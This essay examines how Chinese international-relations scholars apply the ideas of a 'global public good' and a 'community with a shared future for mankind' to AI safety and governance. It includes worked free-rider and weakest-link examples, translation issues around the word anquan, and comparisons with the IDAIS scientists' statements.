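# AI safety as a global public good and a shared future: how Chinese international-relations scholars frame AI catastrophe

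## What do "global public good" and "community with a shared future" mean?

Chinese scholars of international politics often use two ideas when they write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The first, from economics, is the global public good, which benefits people in all countries, cannot be withheld from anyone, and does not run out as people use it. Many of these scholars call AI safety a global public good, and some say the same of AI itself. The second is the "community with a shared future for mankind", which China's leaders describe as the aim of their foreign policy. It means a world order of interdependent states that are equal in sovereignty and develop together. Scholars discuss the risks of AI within this framework, including catastrophic risk, which is very large or irreversible harm caused by loss of human control over an AI system, misuse, or military use.

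Chinese scholars use the ideas of a "global public good" and a "community with a shared future" to argue for a central role for the United Nations, help for developing countries that want to build and govern AI, and joint management of risk. "Public good" is a technical term with criteria that something can fail to meet, while "shared future" is a political phrase with a history, and its meaning depends on who uses it and where.

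### Public goods and free riders

Economists call a good public if it is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves as much of it for everyone else. One person can listen to a symphony without leaving less of it for the next listener, whereas a grain of rice feeds only one person. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it, as with the light of a street lamp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the first criterion to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959.

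| | One user leaves less for others | One user leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Providers can shut people out** | Private good: food, clothes, a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: a cinema showing, a satellite network |
| **Providers cannot shut people out** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: national defence, a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

The international examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, who include Oxford researchers and co-authors from several countries, including China. Neither test depends on whether a government or a company provides the good. Technology and law can change how a good is classified. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because broadcasters could not easily stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology now lets them. A scientific idea is open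 to all until somebody patents it. This helps explain why scholars disagree about which AI-related thing belongs in the bottom right of the table.

Countries tend to provide too little of a public good because the provider bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. For example, ten countries might each be able to do one unit of safety work, such as developing a method for testing dangerous AI models that all ten can then use. Each unit costs the country that does it 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including the provider. The group as a whole gains 7, but the provider loses 2, so a country that considers only its own gains and losses will not do the work.

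A country still does better by holding back when others join in. If *j* of the other nine countries do their unit, a country that holds back ends up with *j*, and a country that joins in ends up with *j* + 1 − 3 = *j* − 2.

| Other countries that provide | Result for a country that provides | Result for a country that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

In every row, a country ends up with 2 more by holding back than by providing. If all ten countries provide, each ends up with 7, compared with 0 if none does. Every country prefers the first outcome, but each would gain by dropping out of it. Economists call this free-riding. It has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

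If four countries keep an agreement to provide safety, each spends 3 and receives 4, while the six outsiders receive 4 without spending anything. A partial coalition can therefore benefit its members, though each would do better still by staying out. A large enough country could also gain by acting alone. If it valued a unit of safety at 4 instead of 1, it would do the work itself and the others would benefit too. Blomquist and colleagues, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, note that great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, for their own reasons, while competition between them undoes part of the benefit.

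The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that free-riding also arises when the contribution is restraint, as when factories limit pollution. If the cost of 3 is the profit and prestige that a country gives up by delaying a risky AI system, the arithmetic stays the same. Companies face the same problem because a firm bears the whole cost of its precautions but gets only a small part of the benefit, which is why Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety.

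The example assumes that units of safety add up, which may not be true of AI. A sea wall around an island protects its people only as well as its lowest stretch does. If AI safety works the same way, one reckless developer can undo the work of nine careful ones, and the main concern becomes whether any developer neglects safety rather than how much safety work is done in total.

Chinese writers usually say *guoji gonggong chanpin* (国际公共产品), "international public product", and they apply it more broadly than economists would. Zhang Dongdong's article on China's global initiatives and AI governance, *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024), opens by calling three diplomatic initiatives international public products for the economic, security and cultural fields. It cites a 2023 article by Cai Cuihong and Yu Dahao that analyses the same initiatives as a supply of such products. In a sense the label is correct,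 because anyone may read a statement of principles and reading it uses nothing up. But a statement costs almost nothing to issue, so the main problem with public goods, who will pay for them, does not arise. A training course or data centre that China provides abroad does cost money, but it is not a public good in the economist's sense, because places are limited and the provider chooses who gets them. In these texts "public" often means "for the use of other countries", and a reader who assumes the economist's definition will read too much into it.

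### How the shared-future formula grew

The Chinese expression *renlei mingyun gongtongti* (人类命运共同体) means roughly "community of human destiny". English translations include "community of common destiny", "human community with shared destiny" and "community of shared future for mankind". Translations of the clause in China's constitution also differ: NPC Observer, a website on China's legislature, uses "for mankind", while China Daily's *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) uses "for humanity".

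The idea entered the Communist Party's top-level vocabulary in November 2012, in the report that Hu Jintao, the outgoing general secretary, gave to the 18th Party Congress. Party leaders deliver such a report every five years, and it sets the official position on all major policy questions. Hu (2012), in *Full text of Hu's report at 18th Party Congress*, gave the idea half a sentence in a passage on mutually beneficial cooperation. He wanted to "raise awareness about human beings sharing a community of common destiny", and explained that a country should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others while pursuing its own interests.

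Xi Jinping developed the idea further in *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development* (Xi, 2013), a speech he gave in Moscow in March 2013 on his first trip abroad as president. He said that countries depended on one another as never before, and that mankind had therefore "increasingly emerged as a community of common destiny". He called for all peoples to share in dignity, in security and in the fruits of development. On security, he argued that no country could meet complex threats by fighting alone, and that the only solution was cooperative, collective and common security.

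He also said that matters within a country's sovereign rights are for its government and people alone, while world affairs are for all governments to handle through consultation. This distinction recurs throughout later writing on the formula. It is already hard to apply to trade or climate. A dangerous AI system in one country's laboratory belongs to both categories, and the Moscow speech includes no rule for that case.

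The Chinese government's September 2023 text, reproduced in The World and Japan Database (2023), says that Xi first raised the vision of a community with a shared future in Moscow. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) traces the concept to Hu's report. The two accounts are compatible, since Hu supplied the phrase and Xi built a programme on it. The 2023 text describes the world it hopes for as open, inclusive, clean and beautiful, with lasting peace, universal security and common prosperity. These goals are broad enough that few governments would oppose them, which is partly why the formula is so easily applied to different topics.

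After Moscow, according to NPC Observer, the present Chinese wording became the official term with Xi's address to the UN General Assembly in 2015, and the Party wrote it into its constitution in 2017. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress added it to the preamble of the state constitution, as part of a package of amendments that passed by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. The preamble now lists building such a community as a goal of foreign policy, directly after the older principles of sovereignty, non-aggression and non-interference. Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the preamble has legal force. Even if it does, the clause refers to "working to build" the community and specifies no particular act.

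Chinese diplomats have meanwhile tried to bring the phrase into UN texts, with mixed results. The Security Council first used it in March 2017. The Belt and Road Portal's *Chinese landmark concept put into UN Security Council resolution* (2017) reports that all fifteen members voted for resolution 2344, which called for regional cooperation in and around Afghanistan "to create a community of shared future for mankind". China Daily's *Xi's proposal noted in UN resolution* (2017) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman who said this reflected the consensus of the international community. The vote is weak evidence for that claim, because the resolution extended the mandate of the UN mission in Afghanistan by one year, and a government could hardly have opposed the extension over a phrase about regional development.

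Three years later some governments did object to a phrase, in the declaration the UN was preparing for its 75th anniversary. The draft was under a "silence" procedure, meaning it would pass unless a state objected before the deadline. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), negotiators had extended the sentence on global governance to end with "to realize our shared vision for a common future". The United Kingdom broke the silence on behalf of itself, the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and India, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. The six asked for "a better future" instead, with a reference to the UN Charter. UNA-UK adds that they were objecting to language they perceived as Chinese, that they got their way, and that the Chinese delegation accepted the removal. Indian officials told The Wire that the objection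 had little to do with that summer's border tensions with China, since India had always resisted the same line in other forums.

These states rejected even a phrase that only resembled the formula. So when a scholar cites UN usage as proof that the world has accepted the shared future, the 2017 vote is weak evidence for the claim and the 2020 episode is evidence against it.

The formula also fits the economic idea less well than writers who use both tend to assume. The ten countries in the example above already share a future, in the plain sense that each enjoys or suffers whatever the group produces, and under that condition each does best by leaving the work to others. Interdependence gives states a reason to want cooperation but doesn't settle who will contribute to it, so a scholar who argues from interdependence to cooperation also needs to explain why states would contribute.

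### The three global initiatives

Between 2021 and 2023 Xi announced three initiatives, which Zhang regards as the practical path towards the shared future. The Global Development Initiative, announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2021, calls on states to put development first and carry out the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, with special attention to poorer countries. The Global Security Initiative, announced at the Boao Forum in April 2022, calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security. It calls on states to respect sovereignty, the UN Charter and every country's reasonable security concerns, and to settle disputes through dialogue. The Global Civilization Initiative, announced at a meeting of political parties from around the world in March 2023, calls on states to respect the diversity of civilizations and learn from one another.

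Zhang holds that the three initiatives depend on each other: development is the material basis, security the precondition and civilization the spiritual support. He starts from these headings and sorts the problems of AI governance under them, as deficits of development, security and civilization. He sees Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a statement of principles for AI, as a concrete step in carrying out all three.

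### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, the absence of accidents, and security, the absence of hostile threat. Zhang's article mentions the Global Security Initiative and, in the next sentence, the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, and both names use *anquan*. A Chinese reader sees a single subject, so the move from a diplomatic doctrine about states to a summit about the behaviour of advanced AI models needs no explanation.

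Translators can mislead readers by rendering *anquan* as either "security" or "safety". In 2021 the computer scientist Huang Tiejun and six co-authors published a paper with the English title "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", on systems that could match people across most mental tasks. English readers would expect it to be about hacking and espionage. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises the paper as dealing with models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines whose "consciousness" escapes control. English-speaking researchers would call nearly all of these safety problems. Conversely, if a translator renders a Chinese official's call for cooperation on AI *anquan* as "AI safety", Western readers will think of loss of control, when the speaker may have meant cyberattacks,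 harmful content or foreign restrictions on technology.

Although *anquan* is ambiguous, Chinese has words that separate accident from hostile use. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, distinguishes *lanyong* (滥用), deliberate misuse, which he would address with law and public scrutiny, from *wuyong* (误用), mistaken use, which he would address with testing and supervision. But when an author writes only *anquan* and draws on both senses, an argument for cooperating against accidents, which rivals may well want to do, seems to justify cooperating against hostile threats, which may come from those same rivals.

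### Who writes, and how to read them

The scholars work in several kinds of institution, of which foreign-policy institutes are the closest to the state. The China Institute of International Studies is the Foreign Ministry's think tank, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations also serves the government. Zhang cites journals published by both. University centres have somewhat more freedom. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has taken part in an unofficial, or "track two", dialogue with Americans on AI and international security.

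Zhang is a lecturer at the School of Marxism of Dalian Maritime University. Chinese universities maintain such schools to teach the compulsory courses in political theory, and much of the research there is about what official concepts imply. A Ministry of Education grant on American strategic narratives in the age of AI, and China's response to them, funded his article. Public-policy schools tend to focus on institutions and regulation. Zhao Jing of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of International and Public Affairs co-wrote the Oxford paper with staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

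All these writers use the official vocabulary to some degree, but that alone is no reason to take their words at face value or to dismiss them. According to Logogram, a newsletter whose author reads the Chinese sources directly, people who know the system avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent figure may occasionally repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not made up its mind, and what they choose to say then is some evidence of what they think. Logogram also doubts that the talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners, since most of it is in Chinese and for Chinese audiences.

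Logogram's advice was about scientists and needs adjusting for foreign-policy scholars. The Chinese leadership has already settled its position on the shared future, so an author who invokes it reveals almost nothing about private belief. Leaving it out would reveal more. The parts that the formula doesn't dictate are informative, such as which risks an author picks out or a proposal that names an institution. Zhang, for example, spends pages on American hegemony in technology, then urges China and the United States to make good use of their official dialogue on AI, which his theme did not require him to do.

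Computer scientists, by contrast, write about the systems and what may go wrong in them, and the remedies they discuss are mostly technical. Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary.

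The scientists are not necessarily more rigorous. Logogram finds the 2021 paper by Huang and his co-authors rambling and in places confused, and points out that Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Still, the two groups often mean different problems by "AI risk". Zhang Dongdong's article raises the question of whether AI will escape human control in a single clause, under the heading of development, and later describes the possible threat to human survival as something that "some countries" worry about. His main concerns are unequal access to the technology, rival blocs and the power to write the rules. These are matters of relations between states, which scholars of international politics know how to analyse.

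## Is the public good AI safety, or AI itself?

Between July and September 2024, four groups of experts published documents that linked AI to the idea of a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues compared them and found that the good was technical safety measures for one group, scientific understanding of AI for another, the ability to govern AI for a third, and a mixture that also included institutions and infrastructure for the fourth. China's leaders have since used a nearly identical phrase for AI itself, and some Chinese scholars use it for almost anything China offers other countries in AI.

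Someone who uses the phrase "global public good" may therefore be making any of four claims: that safety from advanced AI is a public good, that knowledge of how to govern AI is one, that AI itself can be one, or that whatever China supplies is one. A reader can accept any of these and reject the rest. The claims also lead to different policies, since governments may have to hold some systems back if safety is the good but should spread AI as widely as they can if AI itself is.

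### Safety from advanced AI

The claim that AI safety is a global public good comes mainly from computer scientists. Its best-known version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where senior Chinese and Western AI scientists draw up joint statements. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The English text of its statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), describes AI safety as "a global public good". The Chinese text calls it *quanqiu de gongtong liyi* (全球的共同利益), "a common interest of the whole world".

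A common interest is a weaker idea than a public good in the economic sense. Two firms with a common interest in a contract will sign it without anybody's help. The economic idea explains why states might fail to do something they all want.

At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists used the stronger term in the title of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). This time the Chinese wording matched. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin heads, used *quanqiu gonggong chanpin* (全球公共产品), "global public product", in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). FAR.AI's Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting, and FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) names Geoffrey Hinton and the Tsinghua public-policy scholar Xue Lan among the participants. The list of signatories,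 *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, includes Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

The signatories warn that loss of human control over very capable AI systems, or malicious use of them, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist. Because the risks are global, they conclude, states must recognise AI safety as a global public good and govern the risks together. They never mention rivalry or exclusion, but their argument easily extends to both. If an AI system that escapes control threatens everyone, then whoever prevents the escape protects everyone. No country can exclude its neighbours from that protection, and protecting one country does not reduce the protection of another.

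This argument works for catastrophes but weakens as the harm gets smaller. If a company makes a diagnostic system more accurate, the hospitals that buy it and their patients benefit, and the company can charge for the improvement. Blomquist and colleagues define AI safety broadly, from biased decisions and breaches of privacy to long-term threats to human agency. Much of the work on the nearer-term problems is ordinary product improvement, which markets and national regulators can at least partly handle. The claim that AI safety is a global public good is most plausible when "safety" means protection from catastrophic risk, which is how the Venice signatories use the word.

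The signatories ask states for three things. Emergency preparedness agreements would commit national safety authorities to register models, report incidents and agree in advance on "tripwires", signs of danger that trigger a response. A safety assurance framework would require developers to produce a safety case, a quantitative argument that convinces scientists the design is safe, before deploying a model above a set level of capability. Independent research would develop ways for states to check the safety claims of developers and eventually of one another. In the longer term, the signatories want an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, so the good they have in mind includes restraint.

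IDAIS also addresses free-riding, though without using the word. Its proposed "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" would be financed by governments, philanthropists and companies, and would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The 2023 statement was more specific, asking leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Venice signatories also suggest making market access depend on compliance with global standards. In the previous section's example of ten countries, holding back always left a country 2 better off than providing. If a country that held back also lost market access worth 3, it would end up 1 worse off, and providing would become the sensible choice. Governments can deny a country access to their markets, so they can use that access to enforce contributions to a good from which no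 one can be excluded.

### Knowledge of how to govern AI

Two months before Venice, Wang, Jia, Zhao, Chen and their colleagues, most of them academics, released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Despite the title, Blomquist and colleagues describe safety as one component of the report's subject, alongside reliability and fairness. The report treats the ability to govern AI as the shared resource, meaning the frameworks, practices and lessons that regulators in one country can take from another, as they do in nuclear safety and aviation. The file name on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website is "AI Governance as Global Public Commons", which replaces "safety" with "governance" and "goods" with "commons". "Commons" is probably a loose translation, since the word usually describes resources that can run out, such as fish stocks, and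 know-how does not.

Knowledge about governance is largely non-rivalrous and non-excludable. If a ministry in Nairobi copies a form for reporting AI incidents from a regulator in Shanghai, the regulator still has the form and, once it has published it, cannot stop others from copying it. But an expert who spends a month training officials to use the form in one capital is not available in another, and Blomquist and colleagues accept that expertise and institutional capacity may be rivalrous and, for a time, excludable.

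Sharing knowledge also leaves the main incentive in place. Suppose advice from abroad cuts the cost of a unit of safety work from 3 to 2. The country that does the work still gets back only 1, so it still loses. It would do the work out of self-interest only if the cost fell below 1. Some precautions, such as a published checklist or a standard test, may be that cheap, and sharing know-how might be enough for these. It almost certainly isn't enough to get a country to delay the release of a profitable model by several months.

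### AI itself

China's leaders go further and describe AI itself as a shared good. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that AI was "common wealth". According to China Daily (2024), he added that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable, and that countries had to close the "intelligence gap" so that none fell behind. Xi Jinping used the economic term in April 2025, when he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI "can be an international public product that benefits humanity". Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), of the School of Marxism at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, quote Xi's sentence in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, in the same passage as China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

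Xi uses *guoji gonggong chanpin* ("international public good") to refer to AI itself, while the Venice statement uses "global public good", in Chinese *quanqiu gonggong chanpin*, to refer to protection from AI. Because the Chinese terms differ by only one word, a Chinese reader could easily mistake the two claims for the same one.

The idea came up again in July 2026, after Xi had opened that year's conference. In *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, Jiang Tianjiao (2026), who studies international affairs at Fudan University, argued that AI should become a "public resource" for common development, not an instrument of competition and monopoly for a few countries. He recommended open-source code and wider sharing of technology. He made a similar case in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), where he also cited computing power that China builds jointly with developing countries.

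"AI" is hard to classify by the two tests because it covers several different things. A published algorithm is a public good. A model that a company runs on its own servers and sells by subscription is closer to a club good, because the company can refuse customers, including whole countries. Computing power is a private good, since a processor being used for one task can't be used for another at the same time. Models whose trained parameters anyone can download come closest to Xi's description, but people who want to misuse them can download them too.

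Governments can also restrict access that was fairly open before. Blomquist and colleagues mention American moves in January 2025 to restrict the international transfer of AI technology, which they think could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Liu and Xu make a similar complaint about American limits on the export of advanced chips, software and equipment to China. The complaint may be fair, but the chips China would like to buy were always a private good.

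Xi's "can be" is therefore better read as a statement of policy than as a classification. It means that governments and companies should choose to make AI widely available. People outside China have said much the same. In September 2024, 21 researchers and policy specialists, including Bengio, issued the *Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of AI*. Blomquist and colleagues set out to separate the meanings of "public good", but they write in one place that the declaration's purpose is to promote AI as a global public good, and in another that it treats scientific knowledge as the good.

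Wide access and safety are compatible as long as the systems are safe. *以善治促善智* (Xinmin 2024) reports that at the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Xue Lan cited an estimate that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and urged governments to take AI safety very seriously. Two months later he was in Venice, where the signatories set a rule for the harder case of a useful system that may also be dangerous. Under that rule, a developer must not deploy a model above the threshold without a safety case. Li's condition that AI be "controllable" is similar, but it includes no threshold and does not settle who judges whether a system meets it.

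### Whatever China supplies

Liu and Xu also use the term in its loosest sense. Their article applies the four adjectives of the Global Security Initiative to AI, and ends its account of Chinese practice with a section on expanding the supply of "public products" for AI *anquan*. They argue that the present system of global governance lacks fair, effective and lasting products of this kind, and that China is supplying them. The English abstract translates *anquan* as "security", but their examples also cover safety. Here is how the six items they list do on the economist's two tests.

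| Item in Liu and Xu's list | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the provider shut others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, China's list of proposed actions (July 2025) | No | No | Public |
| "Shanghai Consensus" of the IDAIS scientists (July 2025) | No | No | Public |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, Chinese guidance on managing risk (September 2025) | No | No | Public |
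| The Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree" proposal for balancing safety and capability | No | No | Public |
| An AI security operations centre that the Chinese company Sangfor has set up in several Southeast Asian countries | Hardly, for the software; yes, for support staff | Yes | Club |
| A supercomputing centre in Zimbabwe, built with Chinese aid | Yes, when it is busy | Yes | Private |

The four public goods are all documents or ideas. The supercomputer and the security service are not public goods, though they may be valuable. A supercomputer may do more for Zimbabwean researchers than any number of declarations, and a company that keeps criminals out of its customers' networks also gives some protection to the people those customers deal with. But the reasons for supplying them are the usual reasons for aid or trade, and the theory of public goods adds nothing to them.

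By Liu and Xu's account, the list also combines documents about catastrophic risk with equipment and services that serve other purposes, though the shared label *anquan* makes it look more unified. They say that the Shanghai Consensus deals with loss of control over AI that surpasses human intelligence, and that version 2.0 of the framework gives more attention to loss of control. Sangfor's product detects attacks on computer networks, and the supercomputer adds computing power.

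It is also odd to count the Shanghai Consensus as something China supplied. Chinese and Western scientists wrote it together, as they did the Oxford and Venice statements, and the meeting took place in a Chinese city. This shows how the loosest meaning of "public good" can include the strictest. Scientists declare safety a global public good, and their declaration then appears on a list of one country's public products.

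The safety framework could lead to a public good in the full sense. If Chinese developers followed it, gave up some speed or profit, and made loss of control less likely, people everywhere would be safer. That benefit would depend on what developers did, and Liu and Xu give no evidence of what any developer changed because of the framework. They report that it exists and describe its contents.

### Three ways to supply safety

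In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by separating a core good from the tools that help provide it. The core good might be a world in which AI systems remain under control. The tools form three layers. The technical layer consists of safe systems, testing frameworks and safety protocols. The next layer is knowledge, which grows more valuable as more people contribute to it but stays concentrated in a few institutions. Above that are institutions, including their rules, their procedures for handling incidents, and their capacity to carry these out. A tool may be excludable even though the core good isn't. For example, a company can keep a testing method secret, but the whole world benefits when the method prevents an accident.

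They do not always keep to the distinction. Their table of possible framings includes computing and training infrastructure for developing countries, which they describe as non-rivalrous because its benefits "multiply with use". Elsewhere they write that computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent are both rivalrous and excludable, which is the sounder view.

Their account of how countries supply public goods is more useful. It distinguishes three patterns, according to whose effort decides the result.

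- **Summed effort.** Every contribution adds to the total. Their model is the control of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming countries. For AI they suggest shared standards for assessing safety.
- **Weakest link.** The lowest effort decides, as with the sea wall. Countries need to watch for disease everywhere because an outbreak can begin anywhere, and unsafe AI development in one place could endanger the rest.
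- **Single best shot.** One success is enough. If a team finds a way to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave as intended, everyone can use the proof technique.

An example with five states shows how much depends on the pattern. States A and B train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, while C, D and E only use AI. The safety efforts of A to E score 8, 3, 5, 2 and 6 out of 10, respectively.

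| Problem | What decides the result | Result | Who can improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shared safety standards | The sum of all five efforts | 24 | Anyone |
| Preventing loss of control of a frontier model | The lower effort of A and B | 3 | B |
| Preventing misuse of widely available models | The lowest effort of the five | 2 | D |
| Inventing a new safety technique | The highest effort | 8 | A, or anyone who overtakes A |

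As long as the danger lies in training and releasing frontier models, protection against loss of control is 3, whatever C, D and E do, and it stays at 3 if A raises its effort from 8 to 10. Misuse is different, because a criminal group can use a widely available model from any of the five states and will prefer the state with the least monitoring. Protection against misuse therefore depends on all five, and D, which trains nothing, is the weak point.

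The weakest-link pattern also changes the incentives. Suppose that each unit of protection against loss of control is worth 2 to A and 2 to B, and each unit of effort costs 1. A spends 8 and B spends 3, and each gets protection worth 6, so A loses 2 and B gains 3. If B raised its effort to 8, each would spend 8 for protection worth 16 and gain 8. B therefore does better by matching A, whereas in the ten-country example each country did best by leaving the work to others. But A also does better by cutting its effort to 3, since it would then gain 3 instead of losing 2. Both can settle at a low level of effort even though both would prefer a high one.

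B might stay at 3 for three reasons. It may doubt that A's effort is real, in which case the verification research that the Venice signatories want would help it check. It may not know how to do better, in which case A has a selfish reason to teach it. Or it may gain from releasing its models sooner. B forgoes an improvement of 5 by staying at 3, so it will stay there if earlier release is worth more than 5 to it. Teaching and inspection would not change that, so B would need a penalty or an agreement with A on pace.

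The strict weakest-link model is a simplification. Suppose each unit of effort halves a state's chance of losing control of a model, starting from 100%. A's chance is then about 0.4% and B's is 12.5%, and the chance that at least one of them fails is 12.8%. One more unit from A lowers this to 12.7%, whereas one more unit from B lowers it to 6.6%, so it makes sense to concentrate on B. But if each unit removed the same amount of risk, say one percentage point, a unit from A would help almost as much as a unit from B, and the outcome would again depend mostly on total effort. Blomquist and colleagues offer no data on which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer affects how much effort the careful developer should keep putting into its own models.

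### Shared responsibility and shared technique

In the example, two states decide whether anyone loses control of a frontier model. Everyone benefits if control is kept, but calling this a good that all humanity must protect is misleading about who must act. Blomquist and colleagues raise this objection to their own framing. They write that people now often treat AI safety as the duty of the leading developers and states, which supports clear moral demands on them. The language of global public goods may weaken those demands by spreading the duty over everyone.

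Liu and Xu partly answer this by proposing that states bear "common but differentiated" responsibilities according to their capacity and international standing, a principle familiar from climate negotiations. On that principle, China should carry one of the largest shares. Liu and Xu write that Chinese technology has reached the first tier of the world's AI development, which would make China A or B in the example. But they also call China the world's largest developing country, a status that has come with lighter duties in climate negotiations. They do not say which description should determine China's responsibilities.

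Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting locally, with national regulators acting first on AI, which would keep it clear who was responsible. Safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food grew out of national responses to particular accidents and scandals, and governments later built international standards on them. This approach suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophic ones. The nuclear industry learned from the accident at Three Mile Island, but some failures of advanced AI might leave no chance to learn. The same paper ends with a warning that the opportunity to correct mistakes may shrink or disappear once advanced systems are in use.

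Some safety work also makes systems more capable, which further complicates the advice that A should help B. Blomquist and colleagues think that governments can share monitoring tools, incident procedures, audits, access controls and shutdown mechanisms with little risk. They worry more about sharing research on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its designers intend, and methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Gains in reliability are also a problem, since a more reliable model is a better product and perhaps a better weapon. Simple tests are easy to share, but evaluations that need advanced AI to run are harder to share.

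If A gives B a technique of the more sensitive kind, B's safety effort may rise from 3 to 5, but B may also build stronger models sooner, so A might reasonably refuse. This is a serious problem for the Venice signatories' proposal that states keep safety separate from their competition over capabilities. Only part of the work can be kept separate, and companies have an incentive to obscure the difference. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers present gains in capability as gains in safety. They also fear that companies will invest less in safety research if others expect them to give the results away.

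Calling safety a public good therefore gives a sound reason to fund it publicly and to find some way of making states contribute. It does not determine how safe is safe enough, who should judge, or how to divide the cost. Nor does it show that every arrangement needs the whole world to take part. If A and B both kept an agreement, that would be enough to raise protection against loss of control, although C, D and E would also suffer from a failure and could fairly demand a say. Preventing misuse of widely available models requires all five. A scholar who argues from global public goods to a central role for the United Nations needs to specify which of these problems the UN would solve.

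## How do Chinese scholars argue from a shared future to shared security from AI?

Unlike the economists, scholars who start from the shared future argue that AI has tied countries' security together so closely that no government can protect its own people while ignoring people in other countries. They draw conclusions from this about alliances, export controls and aid. Liu and Xu, whose list of Chinese "public products" appeared in the previous section, make this argument most fully.

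### An "AI security community"

Liu and Xu use each of the four adjectives of the Global Security Initiative for a different part of their argument. "Common" security supplies the goal, which they call an AI security community. They base it on the claim that countries' security interests in AI depend on one another, since a risk in one region may spread everywhere. They infer that all states have an equal right to take part in governing AI and a share of the responsibility for it. Much of their later argument relies on a further rule, that no country's progress in AI should rest on restricting another's security interests or its right to develop. American limits on chip exports to China plainly break this rule.

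Under "comprehensive" security, the most basic task is to protect each state's digital sovereignty. The other tasks concern data, algorithms and computing power, and include overcoming bottlenecks in advanced chips and building computing infrastructure that a country controls itself.

The method is "cooperative" security, which means that states should talk, share information, agree on standards and coordinate supervision, with the UN in the central role. Liu and Xu borrow another scholar's picture of a global network led by the governments of the major countries and joined by companies and non-governmental organisations. Leadership by the major countries fits poorly with equal participation by all states, though it may be more realistic.

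"Sustainable" security rests on development, so countries should keep innovating, use AI in industry and share the gains. This follows the Party's formula that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition of development.

### Deficits, fences and Chinese values

Zhang reaches similar conclusions through a different argument. He identifies gaps in global governance, blames each on a Western idea, and offers one of China's three initiatives as the replacement.

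| Field | What Zhang finds wrong | The Western idea he blames | What he would put in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Rich countries hold most of the technology and write most of the rules | Growth first, on Western terms | Common development, with priority for poorer countries |
| Security | States disagree about risks and regulation, and lack shared terms | Absolute security, which states seek through alliances | Universal security, which respects every state's reasonable concerns |
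| Civilization | States share few values and treat AI as an ideological contest | Clash and superiority of civilizations | Mutual learning between civilizations |

The middle row is the weakest, because the problems Zhang describes there don't come from the belief in absolute security that he blames. He reports that some countries worry about threats to human survival while others worry about discrimination, surveillance and data leaks. He adds that countries differ on whether to put safety or growth first, and that companies want profit while public authorities want control. People could disagree in all these ways without believing in absolute security, and they surely do so inside China. The idea of universal security also doesn't help a government decide which risk to deal with first. Zhang is more useful when he suggests that states agree on neutral definitions of basic terms, such as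 "autonomous weapon", before they try to build a grand system.

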